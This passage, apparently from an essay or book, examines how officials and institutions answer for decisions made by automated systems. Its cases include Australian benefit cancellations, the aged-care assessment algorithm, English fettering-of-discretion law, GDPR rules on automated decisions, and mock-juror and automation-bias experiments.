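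On 8 April 2022 a new Act changed "must" to "may". An official who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. If that person had overslept, the excuse would be poor, but an official might well think four weeks without income was too harsh a penalty for arriving five hours late.

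The two agencies did not change the program. It went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure, and 964 people lost their benefits this way before DEWR stopped it in July 2024. Anderson found the cancellations unlawful because the law required someone to consider each person's circumstances first. An official who had done so might still have cancelled some of the payments.

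Anderson blamed the officials as well as the program, finding that "the decision-makers themselves did not embark upon that discretionary consideration". On its own, this finding makes the officials sound like Winograd's clerk. Parliament had given them a choice, but for more than two years they acted as if it hadn't.

But officials who did not know about the power cannot be said to have neglected it. The agencies had not changed their procedures, and DEWR had decided to leave the process in the official guide to social security as it was, so an official who worked from the guide would probably not have known that the law had changed. Even an official who had read the Act had no way to act on it, because she could save the payment only by recording an excuse that she did not believe. Anderson concluded that the system had both constrained the officials and led them not to consider the question.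 They had authority but little practical power, the reverse of the clerk who could secretly alter the date of an assessment. The finding is therefore good evidence that officials failed to exercise a discretion, but not that they had stopped caring about results.

### Why nobody changed the program

DEWR told Anderson that it had meant the new wording to reflect what officials already did, so it saw nothing to change. The policy staff who asked for the amendment thought the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment implied, and later said it was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

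Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, while DEWR was drafting the bill, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia did not raise the matter again.

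This is probably the best real example so far of Winograd's argument about divided knowledge. The result could go wrong without anyone being callous, because the people who drafted "may" knew too little about the program and those who knew the program didn't think hard enough about the word. The case also shows the argument's limits, because somebody did ask the right question and could have insisted on an answer. Legally, the decisions were also those of DEWR's secretary, because Australian social security law treats an authorised program's decisions as the secretary's own, though she presumably saw none of the 964 files at the time.

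Later checks also missed the error. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency assumed that it supported the automated cancellations. DEWR tested the program against its own business rules, a test that an unlawful program can pass every year, and could not satisfy Anderson that it had also tested the program against the law.

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on something else pointed out the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a different section of the law, and DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September. Its staff told the Ombudsman's office about this in late November.

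Anderson was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought it knew enough to act after the draft advice in March, and that by waiting it passed the risk to job seekers. This criticism is fair, because somebody whose payment is wrongly cancelled can lose their home, whereas wrongly continuing a payment costs the government a few hundred dollars a week. Still, DEWR stopped about four months after receiving the draft advice, and no court case forced it to, which is considerably better than what happened under Robodebt.

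Robodebt also contributed to a delay in digital protections for job seekers. The 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to make these protections, but after the Robodebt inquiry reported, she put this off so that they would match the government's wider response to the inquiry. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the protections still did not exist.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted all the recommendations, including annual training in how to exercise discretion and a bar on resuming the cancellations until the agencies had fixed their systems as well as their policies. Both measures were necessary, because training officials to weigh a person's circumstances is pointless if their next click cancels the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) followed in December and covered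 remedies for the people affected and decisions by the outside firms that deal with job seekers.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want government-funded care at home apply to Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. An assessor collects information about the person's situation and enters it in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines 11 existing questionnaires and scales, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and a second sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

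The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm". The tool is therefore more like the expert systems that Winograd criticised than like a learned model.

After the algorithms have run, the assessor prepares a support plan and approves some services, as SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains, but only within the limits set by the result. She cannot replace the result, even if she thinks it clinically wrong. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

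HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the tool's results, but that this ability disappeared without announcement when the programme started. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended.

The health department had considered overrides before the tool's launch. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email with the subject "Dot points on override", sent on 14 October 2025, eighteen days before the launch. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that other released emails show the department warning the minister, three days before the launch, that assessors would be unable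 to override the tool. If that is right, the health department and its minister knew that assessors would have no discretion, whereas DEWR overlooked a discretion that Parliament had created.

### What the Ombudsman found, and what he did not test

Anderson published his second report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The public had no adequate explanation of how an assessor's entries led to a result. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

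The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Critics had said there was no trial. Both may be partly right, because Anderson found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing whether people can answer a questionnaire also does not show what happens when nobody is allowed to correct the score.

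Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or work out how often they were wrong. His report is therefore strong on law and administration, but it does not show whether assessors would set funding levels better than the algorithm. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". That is a judgement about whether the department has given people grounds for trusting the system, which it could fail to do even if the algorithm were accurate.

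He made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the official responsible for an assessment could substitute her own decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also wanted a thorough review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, stronger audits, clearer explanations of how to challenge a result, and an independent check of the clinical questions he had not examined.

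The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides, and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, describes a procedure announced in July that lets assessors ask the department to look at decisions they think are wrong. Anderson doubted that it was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review process for certain decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which should report in the first half of 2027.

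Referral is better than nothing because it gives the assessor somebody to tell. But she has to persuade an official who has never met the person, and "exceptional" poorly describes the problem if the tool is wrong about an ordinary condition. A fault affecting every patient with early Parkinson's disease, for example, would produce thousands of similar cases.

### The bill to restore the override

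Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had already introduced a bill in June to let assessors overrule the tool, as HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reported. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate voted for it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Like Spanish police officers using VioGén, they would be able to correct the tool in only one direction.

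A bill needs the approval of both houses, and the petition claims that the government is blocking this one. A petitioner is not an impartial source, but the claim fits later evidence. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* describes a Senate committee's interim report in November that was still asking for a change in the law to allow overrides, so the bill had probably not passed by then.

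### Why the review outcomes give no error rate

People who disagree with a result can ask for a review. The Aged Care Guide reported the outcomes in July 2026. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Any error rate calculated from these figures depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator.

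| What the 132 changed decisions are divided by | Share changed |
| --- | --- |
| The 224 reviews that ended in a decision | 59% |
| All 541 outcomes | 24% |
| All assessments, if there had been 100,000 | 0.13% |

None of these figures is the tool's error rate. The first two cover only people who asked for a review, and people who think a result is wrong are more likely to ask. The last counts the result as correct for everyone who did not ask, including people too ill or confused to do so.

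A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose the tool sets support too low for a share *e* of people, a fraction *a* of them complete a review, a fraction *b* of everyone else does so too, and reviewers always decide correctly. Then

changed ÷ affirmed = *ea* / ((1 − *e*)*b*)

The observed ratio is 132/92, or about 1.43. The tool could be wrong for 2% of people, if those people were about 70 times as likely as others to complete a review, or for 20%, if they were about six times as likely. We cannot determine from the outcomes which figure is closer to the truth.

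Reviewers also make mistakes. They may change a decision because the assessor made an entry error or because the person has since become frailer, neither of which is an error in the algorithm. If reviewers must run the same algorithm, an affirmed decision shows only that the entries were right. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have got what they wanted another way; others may have given up or died. Almost nobody asks for a review because they received too much.

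The number of requests is no better a measure. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a partisan page, cites evidence to the Senate of 989 requests in the tool's first five months, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 14 times as many a month. Some of the increase may reflect publicity, or anger at the wider reforms. Requests could also rise even if the algorithm were no worse than what came before, because assessors can no longer correct mistakes themselves and families have to ask somebody else to do it.

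### The government's case for consistency

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Several organisations carry out assessments under contract. If each assessor could set the level she thought right, people with the same needs might receive different amounts.

The queue strengthens this argument. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. An assessor who moves one person up the queue moves others down. She meets only the person she is assessing, so even if she is sincere, her overrides will tend to move people up. The bill would write that tendency into law. By Anderson's own findings, the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, which also makes it riskier to let them overrule the tool.

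It also makes the tool less consistent than the government suggests. The algorithm treats identical entries identically, but different assessors may enter different things about the same person. Polish counsellors influenced a person's profile by choosing among the permitted answers, and an Australian assessor who learned the rules could do the same. Publishing the rules, which Anderson rightly wants, would make this easier. Letting assessors override the tool openly, with written reasons, might then be more consistent than banning overrides, because the department could see where and how often assessors disagreed with the tool.

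Treating people alike is fair only if the rule groups them by the right similarities. If the tool gives too little weight to diseases that get worse quickly, it will consistently underestimate the needs of everyone who has one. Open Forum points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how those people fare. Without such studies, the government has not shown that the tool is accurate, even if it is uniform.

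The claim that money is the constraint is also open to dispute. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. The minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers. If he is right, help is still scarce and the queue still matters, but the shortage is more of carers than of money.

### Losing power without losing commitment

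Anderson's two reports describe workers who sent out decisions they had not made. A claimant would have noticed little difference between the two cases, because in each someone listened, typed, and then told him the outcome or let him learn it from a letter.

| | Job-seeker payments | Home-care assessments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority to decide otherwise | Yes, from April 2022 | No |
| Practical means of doing so | None, short of a false entry | None, short of a false entry |
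| What workers probably knew | Not that the law had changed | That they could not override the result |
| Reported reaction | No protest by officials in Anderson's account | Public complaints from assessors |

The last row matters most for Winograd's claim. In April 2026, Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported that assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. If they had come to see their job as entering answers correctly, they would have had no reason to object, since the tool let them do that. They objected because they thought the results were wrong for the people they had visited. They seem to have kept their commitment to results even though they had lost the power to act on it.

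We cannot tell from complaints in the trade press how many assessors feel this way, because those who do not mind are unlikely to contact a journalist. Some who complain may be defending their professional standing, much as Los Angeles police officers resented software that tracked them. Other critics also have interests at stake. Ageing Australia, which says it has more than 150 examples of wrong results, represents care providers, who earn more when their clients have more funding. But even a modest number of sincere protests is enough to show that workers can lose power over a decision without losing their commitment.

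The assessor is also telling the truth when she gives a family the system defence, because by law the algorithm sets the level and she cannot change it. Like Nadia, the clerk whose program had no override, she has a full excuse for the result, but she would have no excuse for failing to help the family ask for a review.

We know much less about the job-seeker officials. They may have been indifferent, or they may have disliked many of the cancellations but believed, as their managers did, that the law required them. Either would explain their silence. If officials object only when they know that a result could have been different, an agency can keep them quiet by not telling them they have discretion.

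Assessors may also protest less over time. The tool had been in use for less than six months when they complained that it handcuffed them, and many could remember making these decisions themselves. New recruits will have no such memory, and if Parliament takes years to restore the override, they may learn the helplessness that Bratus and Shubina describe.

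## How courts, regulators and jurors treat the defence

The aged-care assessor can truthfully blame the tool because the law gives her no say in the result. But when Parliament has given an official a choice and she claims she had to follow a rule, English judges treat that as evidence that she acted unlawfully.

Jeanell Hippolyte's father belonged to the Windrush generation, the people who came to Britain from the Caribbean after the Second World War. She applied to settle in the UK under a scheme for people who had lived there continuously since arriving as children. The Home Office refused because, although she had arrived at 17, she had spent 2003 to 2006 abroad. Her lawyers pointed out that the Immigration Act 1971 lets the home secretary allow people to stay even when they meet none of the published criteria. The Home Office replied that "discretion was not considered appropriate to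 apply as mandatory requirements have not been met".

That reasoning is circular, since the discretion exists for people who do not meet the requirements. In *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in November 2025, the Court of Appeal relied on that sentence to find that nobody had considered using the discretion at all. The Home Office lost partly because it had used the system defence in its letter.

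### Refusing to listen

Lawyers call this error fettering a discretion. An authority with a choice may adopt a policy for making it, but may not apply the policy as if the choice did not exist. In the leading case, from 1971, the Board of Trade could give grants for equipment but had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The Board refused to pay and won, because it had considered the company's arguments carefully before keeping to its policy. Lord Reid said an official must be "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

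The rule requires a decision-maker to be willing to make exceptions, even if she never makes one. Olive, who has not used her override in six years, could in theory satisfy it by reading each file and finding no reason to depart from the program. If she has never considered departing from it, she is fettering her discretion, even if nearly all her decisions are correct. A court cannot tell which she has been doing from the number of overrides, but it can from a letter like the one to Hippolyte.

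The residence rule in Hippolyte's case was a generalisation of the kind Schauer described. The trial judge called it a proxy for strong ties to the UK, and Hippolyte said she had such ties despite her three years away. The Home Office also argued that she had used the wrong form. A policy about forms can also fetter a discretion, and Lord Justice Singh replied with the example of an authority that accepts applications only online and so never hears from someone without a computer.

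The court told the Home Office to decide again, but said that it might lawfully refuse her again. The trial judge had denied her even this modest remedy because he thought it highly likely that the result would be the same. Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, describes this as the first time an appeal court has reversed a judge's refusal on that ground. The appeal judges required the department to think about the case, but they did not ask who wrote the letter or whether that official was to blame, and they did not make anyone answer for the outcome.

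The rule against fettering does not help Nadia's claimant if the statute says that she "must" refuse him, because she then has no discretion to fetter. The home secretary may also treat the Immigration Rules as mandatory, partly because Parliament can reject them. But an official who makes an unexplained exception to a policy can end up in court too, because a policy may entitle people to expect that the authority will follow it, as the Supreme Court explained in a 2021 judgment.

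Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on the Hippolyte case, warns authorities against letting a "computer says no" approach take over as they automate. A few weeks before the ruling, Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, suggested in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) that it may be unlawful to use an automated system with no human oversight where Parliament has given somebody a discretion. He also asked whether the authority has the power to decide by machine at all, a question that comes before fettering. English law treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's own, but Sales thought nobody should assume that this extends to a program. Australian social security law settles the point by statute, as the job-seeker cancellations showed.

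### Inquiring into the machine

An official who signs a machine's recommendation may still have made the decision. Ministers routinely sign what their advisers recommend. According to Sales, courts have objected when a third party dictated the decision or the minister acted as a rubber stamp. He thought relying on automated advice could be lawful if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

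She may also need some reason to think that the advice is any good. English law has required reasonable inquiries since a dispute over schools in Tameside in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and drop its predecessor's plan to replace them with comprehensives. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords held that he had acted unlawfully. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

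Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the same duty should cover AI recommendations, so that an authority relying heavily on a system should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. But the duty is weak. In a later dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to find out. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and showing that another inquiry would have been sensible is not sufficient. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq would keep it, because information about a system can become so important to a decision that deciding without it is irrational.

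Sales listed what a court might expect the human decision-maker to have considered: whether the inputs are relevant to the decision, how accurately the system performs in real use, what it leaves out, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction. A clerk with two minutes and fifteen seconds per case cannot investigate any of this. Her department could investigate most of it before buying the program and again every year. The clerk's part is to notice information about the case in front of her that the program has left out, such as a letter from a hospital.

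If courts adopt Huq's approach, it should put most pressure on whoever chose the system. It would also give Sam's five late letters some legal importance. A department that receives such reports and keeps relying on the program has less excuse than one that has never heard of a problem, although it might still win under the existing test.

### When a decision counts as automated

Under data-protection law, a claimant's rights can depend on whether a human being took the decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects the article with a fine of €825 million for Uber.

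The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a company can have a person confirm the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of the method but kept the weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had observed that lenders refuse almost everyone whose score is too low.

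The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not find out how SCHUFA had calculated her score, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her. This is an example of the divided knowledge Winograd described. How strongly a lender must rely on the score is still open to argument. The ruling seems to cover a bank that refuses 99% of people with low scores, but it might not cover one that refuses 60%.

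Britain has since written its own test into Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the amended British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires the organisation to tell people about such a decision, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. None of these safeguards applies when a human was meaningfully involved, even if the machine's advice strongly influenced her. A claimant whose official considered his case but gave too much weight to a bad score therefore gets little help from Article 22C and has to rely on ordinary appeals or on the Tameside duty.

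The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. Under the draft criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must, in every case, review the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, nor is having designed the system or entered the data.

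| What happens to the claim | Is it solely automated under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Nadia types in the facts and the program refuses | Probably, though there is a complication about simple rules |
| Nadia has an "approve" button but no time to read the file | Probably, because her involvement is a token |
| Olive can override the program but never considers doing so | Probably, for the same reason |
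| Tess's supervisor reads the file and confirms the refusal | Probably not |

Programs that apply a simple rule set by a person complicate this. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others. The ICO says that a human made that decision. The same could be said of a program that refuses a disability benefit to everyone recorded as missing an assessment without notice. The claimant would then lose the safeguards against machine decisions because a human had decided, even though that human had drafted the rule without ever hearing of him. The ICO might well answer that refusing a disability benefit is very different from declining a card, but its draft does not define the line between them. The kind of program that Winograd criticised could end up less regulated than a learned model.

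The draft also relies heavily on the organisation's own account of what its staff do. An agency has a reason to describe Olive as meaningfully involved, because this relieves it of four duties. Many organisations already seem to misjudge whether their staff are meaningfully involved. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its conclusion that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

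The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), and courts will have to take account of a separate statutory code once the ICO has finished it. Australia has drawn the boundary elsewhere. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must also disclose programs that substantially *inform* a person's decision. This avoids arguments about how much thought the person gave the decision, but disclosure in a privacy policy will do little to help a claimant.

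On paper, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to be more than a formality. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used for benefits, credit and recruitment, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

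These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone systems in August 2026, but Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, reports that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone them. The new dates, which became law in July, are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will probably not cover the missed-assessment program either, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

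### The chatbot and the recruiter

Institutions also have to explain who made a decision, and their account depends on what they are accused of. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount later. The airline did not allow this and refused his claim for the difference, which was $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

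Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said the airline was in effect presenting the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal awarded the claimant, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

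This ruling is famous for rejecting the idea that a machine can be responsible for its own actions, but it is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The tribunal used the words about a separate entity to summarise a poorly explained argument, and the airline's lawyers may never have meant to make that claim. Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it, and a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. Still, a better-prepared airline seems very unlikely to win on this point, because a chatbot has no money to pay a passenger and would not be deterred by losing.

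Workday, which sells recruitment software, uses the opposite defence, saying that its software evaluates qualifications and that employers decide. Derek Mobley sued it for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and all of them rejected him. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday must answer claims under California civil-rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, including a claim that its tools used signs of disability such as gaps in work history. The same judge had earlier accepted that a vendor may be liable if employers hand part of their hiring over to its tools. Neither ruling establishes that the software discriminated against Mobley.

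Montgomery regards two explanations as equivalent because an institution can use either to disown a decision. It can say that the machine acted alone or, when that doesn't suit it, that a human reviewer was in charge. The second explanation makes the reviewer what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

I would separate them, though, since one of them may be true.

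Air Canada's argument fails whatever the facts are, whereas Workday's depends on how employers use its output. Recruiters are making the decisions if they read the applications and often disagree with the software, but not if they never see the people it screens out. Mobley says that one rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which makes it seem unlikely that a person read his application carefully. SCHUFA made much the same argument about lenders, and it failed because the lenders nearly always followed the score.

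The ICO takes a similar view of AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that when the ICO asked for evidence about them in October 2026, an official said that their autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, so that an organisation can say in advance who owns it.

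### Predicted lengths of care

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth also depends on who made the coverage decisions. The estates of two patients sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the program's predictions to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and disciplined employees who deviated from those predictions. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow the government's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

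The complaint also alleges that the program has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. This figure has the same weakness as the Australian review outcomes, since it covers only decisions that people challenged. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The appeals would therefore show that 0.18% of the refusals were wrong, and the other 9,980 would remain unexamined.

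In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The insurer's documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. If the case reaches a verdict, the jury may have to decide whether a doctor who signs off on a program's prediction has made the decision, as the documents promised. The allegation about discipline matters to that question because an employee who risks her job by disagreeing has much less authority than her title suggests.

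### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly, so a defendant who disputes its output must first produce some evidence of a fault. The prosecution then has to prove that the computer was reliable.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical as computers became more complex and more common, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then applied the ordinary presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

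The presumption that a computer was working properly is sensible for a speed camera or a till receipt, since trials would take much longer if someone had to prove that every device worked. But it assumes that the defendant can find evidence of a fault. In the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and a postmaster could see only that the total was wrong. The presumption gave legal force to the accuser's claim that "that's what the system says" and left the defendant to explain why the system might be mistaken.

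The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025 on possible reform of the presumption that computers work correctly. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the rules on automated decisions that June, left the presumption in place. Requiring a system's owner to disclose its known faults would deal with much of the problem without making prosecutors prove that every till works.

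### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Judges and regulators decide whether the defence is legally sound, but American juries often decide whether a professional behaved reasonably. Experiments with mock jurors are the closest test yet of whether onlookers blame someone less for following a system.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

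When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, they judged him about the same whether he accepted the advice or gave the standard treatment instead. Participants apparently gave credit both for doing what doctors normally do and for following the AI, so a doctor who could do both was safest. AI advice could therefore make doctors more willing to try unusual treatments, which is good for patients only if the advice is good.

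In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some heard that an AI had also found nothing, some heard that it had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, and some heard nothing about AI.

| What participants heard | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
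| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants clearly blamed the radiologist more for disagreeing with a correct AI. They blamed the radiologist only slightly less when the AI made the same mistake than when there was no AI, and that difference could have been due to chance. The AI's error was therefore a rather weak defence, while the patient's lawyer could make good use of a correct AI finding that the radiologist had rejected. Participants tended to judge the radiologist less harshly if they also learned how often the AI made errors, presumably because it is easier to reject a flag in good faith when the program raises many false alarms.

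Neither experiment involved a clerk, and people may expect more independent judgement from a doctor than from a clerk. The participants did not deliberate as a jury, and they judged only cases that had ended badly. Showing them only bad outcomes is realistic, because a doctor who correctly overrules a machine seldom gets sued, but it means the participants gave the doctor no credit for correct decisions.

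The effect on a worker who wants to avoid blame is easy to work out. Suppose that following the system leads to harm with probability *p*, and that she gets the blame for a share *b* of those harms. Overriding it leads to harm with probability *p*′ and blame for a share *b*′. Overriding is better for the people she serves when *p*′ < *p*, but it is safer for her only when

*p*′ < (*b* / *b*′) × *p*

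Using the brain-bleed figures as an illustration, *b*/*b*′ is 50.0/72.9, or about 0.69. If following the system harms 10 people in 100, overriding it is safer for her only if it harms fewer than 7. Even if she knew that her own judgement would harm only 8, it would be safer for her to follow the system.

Radiologists probably feel more pressure to follow the AI when it flags something than when it does not. A doctor who thinks a flag is a false alarm can protect herself by ordering another scan, which takes the patient's time and causes worry but rarely leads to a lawsuit. She has no similar reason to ignore something she has found and the AI has missed. The threat of blame for overriding the AI should therefore lead to too many follow-up tests, because doctors who trust their own judgement do not expect a jury to trust it.

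## Trials of measures meant to restore responsibility

The mock jurors assigned blame after a disaster, but there are other ways to make people answerable. Researchers have tried telling people in advance that they will have to explain their decisions, asking about their reasons instead of their results, and withholding the machine's advice until they have made their own decision.

### Answerable for accuracy, or for speed

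Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured how people use an automated aid when they are not held accountable for their decisions. Eighty students flew simulated flights, responding to gauges and points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the instruments never were. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On another six occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

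The students with the aid still got more events right overall, 88.67 of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, because it helped with the other 88. A measure therefore has to make people check the aid, since simply making them ignore it would do harm.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in a similar simulation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to answer for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not help in the same way. This matters for benefits offices, which often hold clerks accountable for how many cases they close. Nadia's managers could truthfully say that she is accountable, even though she answers for speed.

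Professionals may respond differently. In a comparable test reported in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), imposing accountability on airline pilots used to computerised cockpits made no significant difference. Perhaps an experimenter can add little to the responsibility pilots already have for their passengers. But the pilots differed in how accountable they felt, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

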